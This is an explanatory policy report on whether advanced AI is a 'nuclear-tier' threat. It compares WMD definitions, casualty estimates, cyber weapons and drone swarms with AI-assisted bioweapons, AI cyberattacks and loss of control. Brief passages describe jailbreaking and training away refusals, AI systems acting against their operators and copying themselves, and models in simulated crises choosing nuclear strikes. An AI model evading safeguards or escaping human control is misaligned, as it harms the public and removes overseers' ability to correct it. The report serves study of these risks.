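# Is AI a nuclear-tier threat? How the classification is made and what it would mean for governance

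## What does it mean to call AI a nuclear-tier threat?

Since at least 2014, technologists, heads of AI companies and, more recently, government officials have compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. Some mean that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war. Others mean that it will decide which states hold power, or that governments ought to inspect and restrict it as they do nuclear material. "Nuclear-tier threat" is an informal label for a danger that warrants the same seriousness, or the same controls, as nuclear weapons. It has no legal definition, and using it gives an official no new powers or duties. The nearest legal category is "weapon of mass destruction", which covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, though its definition varies between texts.

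By 2026, the nuclear analogy for AI was common in Washington. In September of that year, Rebecca Gibbons wrote in War on the Rocks that analysts had compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and judged that the nuclear analogy had prevailed. Its meaning is still unclear, because people who use the same words often disagree about what they are claiming and what the claim applies to.

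### Models, weights and compute

Most people who make the comparison are thinking of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train these models using software that goes through an enormous body of text and other data, makes predictions, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its next predictions. After training, the weights are a set of computer files, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

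Training and running an AI model both take computing power, or "compute". Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model requires very large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so people who want something to count and inspect, as nuclear inspectors count uranium, often choose compute.

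Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. This choice affects whether a government can cut off access to a model. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government placed an export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The order could work because Anthropic held the weights. If the company had already published them, copies would have kept running on machines it did not own.

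Developers also build model safeguards into their own products, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Users sometimes get round these with cleverly worded requests, which is called jailbreaking, and a person who holds the model's weights can often train the refusals away. In nuclear policy, "safeguards" has an older and different meaning. IAEA safeguards are outside checks on governments, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that oversees civil nuclear programmes, uses accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

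### Who has made the comparison

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared AI to nuclear weapons as early as August 2014. In a tweet reproduced in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". CIO Dive reported that he dropped the "potentially" at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2018, and Global News' *Elon Musk calls lack of A.I. oversight ‘insane’* (2018) reported that he tied the warning to a demand for government oversight. He has since kept roughly the same estimate of the danger but changed his view of the remedy. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent and could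 see no way to stop AI's momentum, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has invoked nuclear inspection more than the bomb. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. An international authority would oversee any effort above a set level of capability or compute, with power to inspect systems, require audits and limit deployment. They cited nuclear energy as a historical example of a technology with existential risk, alongside synthetic biology. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had already made the same appeal at a US Senate hearing that month. Altman repeated it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and also warned against centralising the technology in one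 company or country, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. The nuclear order combines inspection with a small group of recognised weapon states, and Altman wants to copy only the inspection.

The best-known text comparing AI risk to nuclear war is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people with professional knowledge of nuclear weapons, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The statement ranks priorities but does not estimate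 how destructive AI is, and one can think that two dangers deserve equal attention without thinking that they are equally likely or equally large.

Descriptions of the statement published the same day were less restrained. The headline of the organisation's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) reported that experts saw threats to human survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Further down the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, made yet another claim, that AI needed the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

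American officials came to the analogy through the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach it first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons cites both. On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told a conference in Washington that it would be "not misplaced" to describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". An agency report in the Straits Times treated the remark as a tacit defence of the recent controls on model releases.

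### Three senses of the label

These speakers are making at least three different claims. The oldest is that AI could cause death or ruin on the scale of a nuclear attack, or worse. Musk's tweet and the word "extinction" in the 2023 statement are examples. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objected to the picture of a sudden, all-or-nothing blow and proposed nuclear winter as a better parallel. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause long after the explosions. On this view, AI does its damage through slow and uncertain cascades, beginning with disinformation and polarisation that are already under way. The objection is a reason to doubt that the harm would be sudden, but it does not settle how many people AI could harm, since a severe nuclear winter could kill more people than the blasts.

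The second claim is about the balance of power between states. Nuclear weapons reshaped world politics for decades after 1945 without being used in war, and AI might do the same. Semana's *Director de la CIA lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la inteligencia artificial* reports that Ratcliffe used his phrase in this sense, to compare AI's strategic effect with that of the Manhattan Project and the Cold War arms race, not to claim that AI works like a bomb. This is the magazine's account rather than a transcript, but it fits the rest of what he said.

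AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains why governments find this sense so pressing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders seem to believe that having a similar fraction of a rival's AI capability would not be enough, because a rival that pulled ahead might stay ahead for good. It is unknown whether they are right, but the fear drives spending either way.

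The third claim is that AI needs some of the controls built around nuclear technology, such as licences, inspections, export restrictions and guarded custody. Altman's references to the IAEA are the clearest example.

A threat can meet any one of these senses and fail another. A natural pandemic can kill on a nuclear scale, but it does not make any government a great power, so it meets the first sense and fails the second. Battleships before the First World War met the second sense and failed the first. Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17 between 1908 and 1912, and AI Frontiers counts this race among the causes of the war, but no battleship could destroy a city in an instant. Ordinary reactor fuel meets the third sense and fails the first. It is low-enriched uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but the IAEA accounts for it and inspects it because further enrichment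 could turn it into material that can.

People often argue from one sense of "nuclear-tier" to another, usually without stating the premise this requires. Gibbons writes that if frontier models pose the existential threat that some experts describe, they should receive the same degree of protection and custody as warheads, but she asks whether that is possible for products whose makers depend on wide distribution. Her doubt is fair, because danger may justify strict controls in principle without showing that controls designed for physical objects will work for digital files. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, in February 2026 shared this worry. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they found the analogy "informative and incomplete" and thought that a body modeled on the IAEA might not suit AI.

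The second and third senses can also lead a government to opposite policies. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power will naturally want to build it faster than anyone else, as the congressional commission advised, while one that thinks AI needs nuclear-style controls will naturally want to restrict it, and possibly to slow down. The two responses are not strictly incompatible, since the original Manhattan Project was both a race and a tightly guarded secret. American policy in mid-2026 was a somewhat similar mixture. In the speech where he spoke of digital nuclear weapons, Ratcliffe also urged the CIA to adopt AI quickly. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," he said, as quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

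### AI inside nuclear command

The use of AI within the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise leaders and transmit launch orders is a separate subject, though the two are easily confused. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting listed eight places where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, from weapons research and maintenance to early warning, planning and the direction of forces. Help with research seemed fairly safe to them, but they thought support for launch decisions could be extremely dangerous. One panelist added that delay is useful in a crisis, because slow human channels leave time to back down.

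AI Frontiers takes a calmer view of the most famous scenario, in which a machine launches the missiles. The article acknowledges a widely publicised King's College London study in which language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but argues that no leader is likely to give a machine that choice. A US defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. This argument is persuasive about formal authority but less reassuring about the information leaders receive before they decide. The article notes that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that new manoeuvring missiles, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut this to under ten minutes. That would leave a leader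 little chance to question what the warning system shows.

An AI error that sets off a nuclear launch is an important danger, but the danger comes from nuclear weapons. The warheads supply the explosive power, and a program far less capable than frontier AI could cause the disaster by misreading a sensor. The nuclear-tier claim is that AI would be a danger of that order even if no missile had a computer attached. The two dangers also need different remedies. Even if Washington and Beijing kept their promise about launch authority perfectly, a model could still help someone make a pathogen.

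### What the label is attached to

Speakers also differ over what they are classifying. The broadest option is AI as a whole, which is the literal meaning of "AI is like nuclear weapons". Few people defend that claim when pressed, since it includes spam filters and satellite navigation. According to Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, Musk said in 2018 that digital superintelligence endangered the human species but that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, did not, though it might eliminate jobs and improve weapons.

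A government can instead classify a particular model, as Washington did in June 2026 when it named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Naming a model is quick and makes the order's scope fairly clear, but the order does not by itself cover a competitor's model with the same abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it separately agreed to let the government vet the partners who would have access. Also that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop the deployment of risky models.

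Classifying a capability avoids that gap, because the rule then applies to any model that can, for example, guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A "capability threshold" is developers' term for the stated level of ability at which stronger protections begin. The difficulty is that someone has to measure that ability before the model is released. A compute threshold is easier to check because it is based on the amount of computation used in training, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

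Rules can also target a particular use of AI. The American rule on nuclear decisions restricts one application and leaves the same software unrestricted for every other purpose. This works when the user is a military under orders, but it does much less against a user who intends to break the rule.

Finally, a government can classify a company. Gibbons describes how the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company kept its limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. She adds that the courts found the action unlawful. On her account, the dispute was about terms of use, so the label was not official evidence that Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous.

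Many disputes about the nuclear comparison arise because people change which AI systems they are discussing, or what they mean by the comparison, partway through. OpenAI's 2023 proposal is often misread this way. In it, Altman and his colleagues were writing about future superintelligence. They judged the risks of existing systems to be commensurate with those of other internet technologies, and wanted models below a high threshold to be free of licences and audits. It is therefore wrong to cite them as having called ChatGPT a nuclear-grade danger. It is also wrong to use their assessment of existing systems as an argument against controls on the models of 2026, because they were assessing the systems of May 2023.

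A change of sense is harder to notice. If a critic says that no AI system has ever levelled a city, and a defender answers that AI will determine who dominates the century, they could both be right. The critic is denying that AI is comparably destructive, while the defender is asserting that it has a comparable influence on the balance of power. They could argue for a long time without addressing each other's claims. Similarly, someone who heard Ratcliffe say "digital nuclear weapons" might have expected him to recommend restraint at the CIA, but he was talking about strategic advantage, which was a reason to hurry.

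To be testable, a claim that AI is a nuclear-tier threat has to specify what "nuclear-tier" means and which AI it is about. "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons" leaves both open. Experts can at least begin to gather evidence for or against a more specific claim, such as "This model, with its safeguards removed, would enable a small group to cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear attack."

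## What puts a weapon in the same class as nuclear weapons?

In 1948, diplomats formally defined a class of weapons like the atomic bomb for the first time. The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments dealt with ordinary arms, so it had to say which arms were not ordinary. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list.

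Anyone who wanted to add AI to the category would have to start with the clause about future weapons. This test is looser than it first appears, because a new weapon could qualify by matching a lethal chemical weapon, which is far less destructive than an atomic bomb. The definition also sets no minimum number of deaths and does not specify who decides whether a weapon qualifies.

TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* reported one proposal to the commission that didn't list specific weapons. Franklin A. Lindsay, an American adviser, suggested covering any invention that could cause death and destruction "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". His wording would probably have covered the firebombs of the Second World War, which killed up to 100,000 people in one raid on Tokyo. The 1948 definition excludes firebombs because they were neither on its list nor new.

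### American definitions

The two main definitions of a weapon of mass destruction in American law differ on whether ordinary bombs count. Section 2332a of the federal criminal code, *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. The penalty can be death if anyone dies. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2332a* summarises the section as covering weapons that spread toxic chemicals, involve biological agents or toxins, or release dangerous radiation, as well as "destructive devices", a term from firearms law that includes bombs and grenades. Federal prosecutors used the section against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of two brothers whose pressure-cooker bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013.

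The definition in section 2302 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2024) is narrower. It covers any weapon or device that can, or is intended to, kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. This excludes a truck full of explosives, however many people it kills. A nuclear bomb qualifies because of its radiation, although blast and heat cause many of the deaths.

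The difference fits the purpose of each law. A prosecutor wants a charge that covers as many bombers as possible. Section 2302 opens a chapter on defence against weapons of mass destruction that also defines terms such as "highly enriched uranium" and "independent states of the former Soviet Union". Neither definition includes a clause about future weapons.

The American military has used another definition, which Franklin (2019) quotes in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that can cause mass casualties or a high order of destruction. It excludes the means of delivery where that is a separable part, so it would count a warhead but not the missile that carries it.

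Presidents can also apply the label without Congress. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. Fentanyl is a toxic chemical, so it harms people in a way that both statutes cover. But dealers sell it to people who want to take it, and most of its victims die one at a time. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and this one is little help in deciding which weapons resemble nuclear bombs.

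In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, Seth Carus of the National Defense University traced the term through disarmament talks, American security policy, Soviet and Russian military doctrine and American political debate (Carus, 2012). He set out the competing definitions and proposed one for the Department of Defense. The university has also published a forecast that the definition will still be uncertain and controversial in 2030, and that the category will be of increasingly doubtful use to analysts. Nothing since then gives much reason to doubt that forecast. A definition broad enough to include a pressure-cooker bomb can't be used to decide whether something belongs in the same class as the hydrogen bomb, so it is more useful to look at what the weapons do.

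### What one attack could do

The standard public comparison is *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which was a research agency of the US Congress. It estimates how many people would die in a single attack on a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. Each range in the table below runs from the estimate for the lowest density to the estimate for the highest.

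| Weapon and load | Conditions | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin nerve agent, 300 kg by missile | Overcast, moderate wind | 60–200 |
| Sarin nerve agent, 1,000 kg by aircraft | Sunny day, light breeze | 300–700 |
| Sarin nerve agent, 1,000 kg by aircraft | Overcast, moderate wind | 400–800 |
| Sarin nerve agent, 1,000 kg by aircraft | Clear, calm night | 3,000–8,000 |
| Anthrax spores, 100 kg by aircraft | Sunny day, light breeze | 130,000–460,000 |
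| Anthrax spores, 100 kg by aircraft | Overcast, moderate wind | 420,000–1,400,000 |
| Anthrax spores, 100 kg by aircraft | Clear, calm night | 1,000,000–3,000,000 |
| Atomic bomb, 12.5 kilotons (Hiroshima size) | Burst in the air | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1 megaton | Burst in the air | 570,000–1,900,000 |

For sarin and anthrax, the analysts modelled how the cloud would drift and drew a line around the area where at least half the people would receive a fatal dose. They assumed that the survivors inside the line would roughly equal the deaths outside it, so they estimated deaths by multiplying the area by its population density. For the nuclear bombs, they counted the area where the blast would reach five pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, which flattens wooden and unreinforced brick houses. They also assumed that the bomb would explode high enough to produce little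 lethal fallout. A bomb that exploded near the ground would have a smaller blast area but would spread radioactive debris much further.

The exact sarin figures are unreliable. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a clean copy of the comparison, confirms the lethal area of 0.8 square kilometres in moderate wind. At the stated population density, that area should give between 2,400 and 8,000 deaths, not 400 to 800. The anthrax and nuclear death tolls do match their lethal areas. The discrepancy does not change the ranking, because even the higher sarin toll is less than a fiftieth of the anthrax toll in the same weather, despite using ten times the weight of agent.

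All of the chemical and biological estimates are also best read as what each weapon could do in the hands of a skilled attacker. They assume that the aircraft releases its load as the right kind of mist, in a long line upwind of people who have no masks and no warning. The Office of Technology Assessment called its own assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and offered the figures as a basis for relative comparison.

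### Why chemical weapons rank lower

A few milligrams of some nerve agents can kill a person who breathes them in, but a tonne kills far fewer people than that dose implies because almost none of it reaches anyone. The agent drifts on the wind, thins out and settles on streets and roofs. Bacteria thin out too, but unlike a nerve agent, a small dose can multiply inside the person who inhales it. Laboratory tests on animals suggested that ten grams of anthrax spores, spread effectively, could cause as many casualties as a tonne of nerve agent.

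An attacker can make up the difference by using more of the agent. The Office of Technology Assessment adapted an estimate from the defence analyst Victor Utgoff in which eight F-16 bombers carrying 7.2 tonnes of the nerve agent VX kill about 125,000 unprotected civilians in a crowded city under optimum conditions. That is well above the toll from the Hiroshima-sized bomb in the table, but reaching it requires an air force and ideal weather. Gas masks and sealed rooms would greatly reduce the deaths.

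The record of chemical warfare is closer to the low estimates. Gas caused 27.3 per cent of American casualties in the First World War, but only about 2 per cent of the gas victims died. In the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, chemical weapons caused less than 5 per cent of more than a million casualties. Fear of chemical weapons can also have a military effect, though that is not mass destruction. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst quoted by the office, argued that they had a critical effect on Iranian morale by late 1987, because troops who felt defenceless would break and run after limited losses.

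The office even suggested that "weapons of mass destruction" might be the wrong name for chemical weapons. They stay in the category partly because people find them abhorrent and most governments have renounced them by treaty. The legal category has therefore never been a simple list of the most destructive weapons, which matters for any new weapon considered for it.

### Why biological weapons are harder to place

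The planeload of anthrax kills more people than the hydrogen bomb on a calm night, but on a sunny day with a light breeze it kills less than a sixth as many as it would on that calm night. Sunlight and drying destroy some organisms, turbulence dilutes the cloud, and rain washes it out of the air. People also differ in how susceptible they are, and an explosive warhead may kill the organisms it is meant to spread. A hydrogen bomb is much less sensitive to these conditions, so a general can predict fairly well what a nuclear strike will do to buildings, but can be less sure of the effects of a biological attack.

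Most biological agents also take days or weeks to do their full damage, which makes them awkward on a battlefield, and they can harm the side that uses them. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that Japan dropped plague-infested fleas on at least 11 Chinese cities before and during the Second World War, killing a claimed 700 civilians. Many later historians have put the Chinese death toll far higher. The office also reports that the attacks caused thousands of casualties among Japanese troops.

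Anthrax does not spread readily from person to person, and neither do most of the agents that military programmes had considered. A contagious disease could keep killing long after the first cloud had dispersed, so the table does not set an upper limit on the harm a biological weapon might do. Contagion deters most governments because an epidemic could spread to their own population or their allies. The office pointed out that a clandestine terrorist might not care about that risk. It also thought it would be difficult but not impossible for a country with advanced biotechnology to engineer a contagious organism and keep the only vaccine.

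### Eight criteria

Deaths are only part of what sets these weapons apart, and the useful measure is deaths per use rather than the total a type of weapon has caused. Conventional bombing killed enormous numbers of people in the Second World War, but it took fleets of aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed that one missile or aircraft with a nuclear or biological payload could kill as many people as thousands of planeloads of conventional arms.

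Seven more criteria follow from the comparison: the speed of the harm, its spread beyond the target, the availability of a defence, the difficulty of acquiring the weapon, the chance of detecting a programme to build it, the chance of identifying an attack and the attacker, and the effect on a state's freedom of action. The table applies them to the three established types, using the office's findings. Costs are in 1993 prices.

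| Criterion | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per use | Tens of thousands to nearly two million | Up to about three million for anthrax in ideal weather | Hundreds to thousands per planeload |
| Speed | Immediate, with later deaths from radiation | Days or weeks | Fast |
| Spread beyond the target | Fallout downwind | Drift on the wind, and contagion with some agents | Drift on the wind |
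| Defence | Shelter outside the central area, or evacuation | Masks and vaccines, given warning | Masks, sealed rooms and some antidotes |
| Acquisition | About $200 million for an open programme making one bomb a year, and 10 to 50 times more for a larger secret one | Under $10 million for a large arsenal | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Detecting a programme | Distinctive plants, many visible from a distance | Small sites with ordinary civilian equipment | Samples can reveal production, if inspectors know where to look |
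| Attribution | Plainly an attack | May pass for a natural outbreak | Plainly an attack |
| Freedom of action | Deters and intimidates without use | Uncertain, though some governments hoped for an equaliser | Slows and frightens troops |

Freedom of action is the hardest of these criteria to measure. A weapon restricts it if other governments give up things they would otherwise have done. The two superpowers built nuclear weapons into their armed forces, but used them mainly to back threats. The office suggested that in some cases a government might frighten an opponent just by giving the impression that it could assemble a bomb in two weeks. Because a weapon can have this effect without killing anyone, the criterion belongs to the claim about the balance of power rather than the claim about destruction.

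Adding the eight results into a single score would be a mistake, because some of them affect both how threatening a weapon is and how well it can be controlled. Nuclear weapons are the hardest to acquire, which makes them less likely to reach a small group and also gives inspectors something to control. Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium was the greatest obstacle for most countries that wanted a bomb. Biological weapons are cheap and easy to hide, which makes them more worrying in one respect and much less suited to nuclear-style inspection.

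A weapon doesn't have to resemble the atomic bomb in every respect. Biological weapons are slow and their use may be impossible to attribute, yet few people would deny that they can be as dangerous. But any claim about destruction has to consider deaths per use first. A pistol is cheap, fast and easy to conceal, but nobody puts it in this class because it kills few people per use.

### Cyber weapons

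People were comparing malicious software with nuclear weapons long before John Ratcliffe of the CIA spoke of "digital nuclear weapons". Two attacks explain much of the interest in the comparison. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, showing that code could break machinery. NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world within hours and cost them billions of dollars.

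Cyber weapons look formidable on several criteria. They act quickly, they can spread far beyond the target, and a programme to build them needs only offices, computers and skilled people. Investigators often take months to identify the attacker. But no publicly known cyberattack has killed people in large numbers, and defenders can disconnect machines, restore data from backups and repair the flaw that let the attacker in. Cyber weapons are also weaker as threats because, although a government can display a missile without losing it, revealing how it would break into a power grid tells its opponent what to fix.

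The best argument for including cyberweapons is that an attacker might use software to release something already on the list, such as toxic gas from a chemical plant. The Office of Technology Assessment noted, with Chernobyl in mind, that even conventional attacks on nuclear power stations could amount to radiological warfare. If code could cause the same release, a lawyer might argue that it was a "device" capable of killing many people through radiation, and so fell within section 2302. That argument is plausible on the wording, but it would apply only to code with that ability and would leave out data theft, the encryption of hospital records and nearly everything else that people call a cyberattack.

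Governments at the UN have mostly worked on rules of conduct instead, such as a voluntary 2015 norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. This seems reasonable, because the same intrusion can be espionage or sabotage depending on what the intruder does next.

### Armed drone swarms

The case for drone swarms is more direct, since they kill people with explosives or bullets. Its main advocate is the American analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who argued it at length in a US Air Force study, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he limited the claim to "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms", in which many unmanned machines cooperate, move by themselves and select their own targets.

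Kallenborn argues that a drone swarm can grow large enough to exceed any threshold for mass casualties. He also argues that swarms are indiscriminate because autonomous decision-making is limited and swarms are complex, so the machines cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, according to a summary of his talk in START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*. He ranks swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear ones. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, later took up the idea in a symposium on the law of armed conflict, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

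Kallenborn's case for counting drone swarms is surprisingly strong under the 1948 wording, which covers later weapons if they match the least destructive weapon on the list. If the estimate of 400 to 800 deaths for a planeload of sarin is roughly right, a thousand drones that each killed one person would meet that standard.

However, the argument from scale would also put rifles and ordinary bombs in the nuclear class, because enough of them would pass any threshold. Nuclear weapons differed from the bomber fleets over Tokyo because one aircraft could do as much damage as many. A swarm of ten thousand drones is more like the fleet in this respect, since somebody has to build, arm, transport and launch every machine. Kallenborn could fairly reply that the fleet needed thousands of trained crew, while a single person might command the swarm. The dispute therefore depends on whether one use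 means one vehicle or one decision to attack. If it means one decision, there is a serious case for including swarms, and there might be one for other kinds of automated attack.

The claim that swarms are indiscriminate may also not stay true. Engineers may improve drones' sensors and software so that they can distinguish a soldier from a child, which will never be possible with anthrax. A swarm that identified its targets well could still kill thousands of people, and it would be strange to remove it from the category because its aim had improved. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn acknowledges that swarms are vulnerable to "information countermeasures" and depend on a strong industrial base. He also records that Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021, though nobody is publicly known to have used one to kill on the scale he describes.

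Another objection is political. Many people distrust the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because the United States used it to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and applying it to more weapons might leave it with even less meaning. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) opens with President Bush's words on the eve of that war and argues that the term is still worth keeping, using swarms as an example.

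No formal process exists for classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The 1948 definition has a clause for new weapons, but no committee decides which ones qualify. American statutes define the category by type of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or explosive) rather than by how much harm it causes. An armed swarm may already qualify under section 2332a, but only because it carries explosives. Governments also have practical reasons not to put swarms in the same category as nerve gas. The United States, China, Russia and Britain would have to condemn weapons they are developing, and most states regard conventional arms as a legitimate means of self-defence.

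## In which respects does AI resemble nuclear weapons?

AI's scores on the eight criteria depend on how it would cause mass harm. Most comparisons with nuclear weapons are based on three possibilities. A person could use a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. A model could break into computer systems and damage whatever depends on them. AI systems could also act against their operators' intentions in ways that nobody can readily stop, which researchers call loss of control.

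The table describes what each danger would be like if it happened, without assessing whether any existing model could cause it. The nuclear entries repeat the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 findings.

| Criterion | Nuclear weapons | AI help with biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack by AI | AI out of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per use | Tens of thousands to nearly two million | The same as for the weapon made | No mass deaths publicly known (disputed) | Unknown, from none to everyone (disputed) |
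| Speed | Immediate, with later deaths from radiation | Fast for chemicals, days or weeks for disease, after long preparation | Minutes to days | Unknown |
| Spread beyond the target | Fallout downwind | Drift on the wind, and contagion with some agents | Through shared software and networks | Wherever the system can copy itself or act |
| Defence | Shelter or evacuation | Masks, vaccines and some antidotes | Repairs, backups and disconnection (disputed) | Switching the system off (disputed) |
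| Acquisition | At least $200 million | Materials, equipment and skill, with AI supplying some of the skill (disputed) | Access to a capable model | Starts with a developer that can train a frontier model |
| Detecting a programme | Distinctive plants | Small sites with ordinary equipment | Ordinary computers | Visible mainly to the developer, if to anyone |
| Attribution | Plainly an attack | Disease may pass for a natural outbreak | Often takes months | May look like the work of human hackers |
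| Freedom of action | Deters and intimidates without use | Little change for most states | Weak as a threat (disputed) | A danger to the state that builds it |

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

When a model helps someone make a weapon, the weapon causes the deaths, so the possible toll depends on the kind of weapon. Help with spreading anthrax could contribute to millions of deaths, while help with sarin would more often contribute to hundreds or thousands. A warning that a model assists with "chemical and biological weapons" groups together two dangers of very different sizes.

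The disputed point of comparison is acquisition, where AI matters if it lets more people make the weapon. Researchers call this effect uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they add AI help to the tools they already have. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that would kill a million people, and that a model raises this to one in 100. The increase of nine in 1,000 adds 9,000 expected deaths for each group that tries. Assessing the model by its uplift therefore requires an estimate of how many such groups there are, whereas considering only the million deaths would put it in the nuclear class regardless.

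Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, take the risk seriously but are unsure whether it is real or hypothetical. They add that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more physics PhDs also makes them easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

The comparison with PhDs is less reassuring than it sounds, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, who may refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a single model can advise thousands of people at once. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that advice is not enough. Someone still has to obtain the organism, grow it, and turn it into a mist that people will inhale. A good adviser could help groups a great deal if they usually fail because they lack knowledge, but would help much less if they fail because the practical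 work is hard or because the police catch them.

### Cyberattacks

Past cyberattacks have not caused mass deaths, but they may be a poor guide to attacks by AI. Human hackers are scarce, so they have to choose their targets. With enough computing power, one person might use a capable model to attack thousands of hospitals, water companies and chemical plants at once. As with drone swarms, the death toll of one use depends on what counts as one use. If it means one decision to attack, the possible toll is much higher than the record of single intrusions suggests. Still, many of these places can run by hand for a while, and nobody has shown that such a campaign would kill people on anything like a nuclear scale.

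It is disputed whether AI is as hard to defend against as nuclear weapons, because the same model can find a weakness for an attacker or for the system's owner. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) mentions that Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model with only a limited group, so that trusted users could repair their systems before others gained access. Nuclear weapons offer no such opportunity, since having a bomb does not make a city's buildings any stronger. The head start only helps those who make the repairs, though, and many organisations are slow to update their machines.

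AI might also make cyberattacks more useful for coercion. A government that demonstrates a cyberattack shows its opponent which flaw to fix. But if a model could find new flaws faster than the opponent could fix them, the government could demonstrate one and keep the rest secret. This would make cyber weapons more like nuclear weapons as a means of coercion, even if they remained far less deadly.

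### Loss of control

"Deaths per use" is a poor measure for loss of control, which can happen without anyone deciding to use anything. A nuclear accident or a stolen warhead is a closer parallel. American nuclear planners use "surety" to mean the assurance that weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control". Gibbons argues in War on the Rocks that surety is much easier to achieve for warheads than for advanced AI models.

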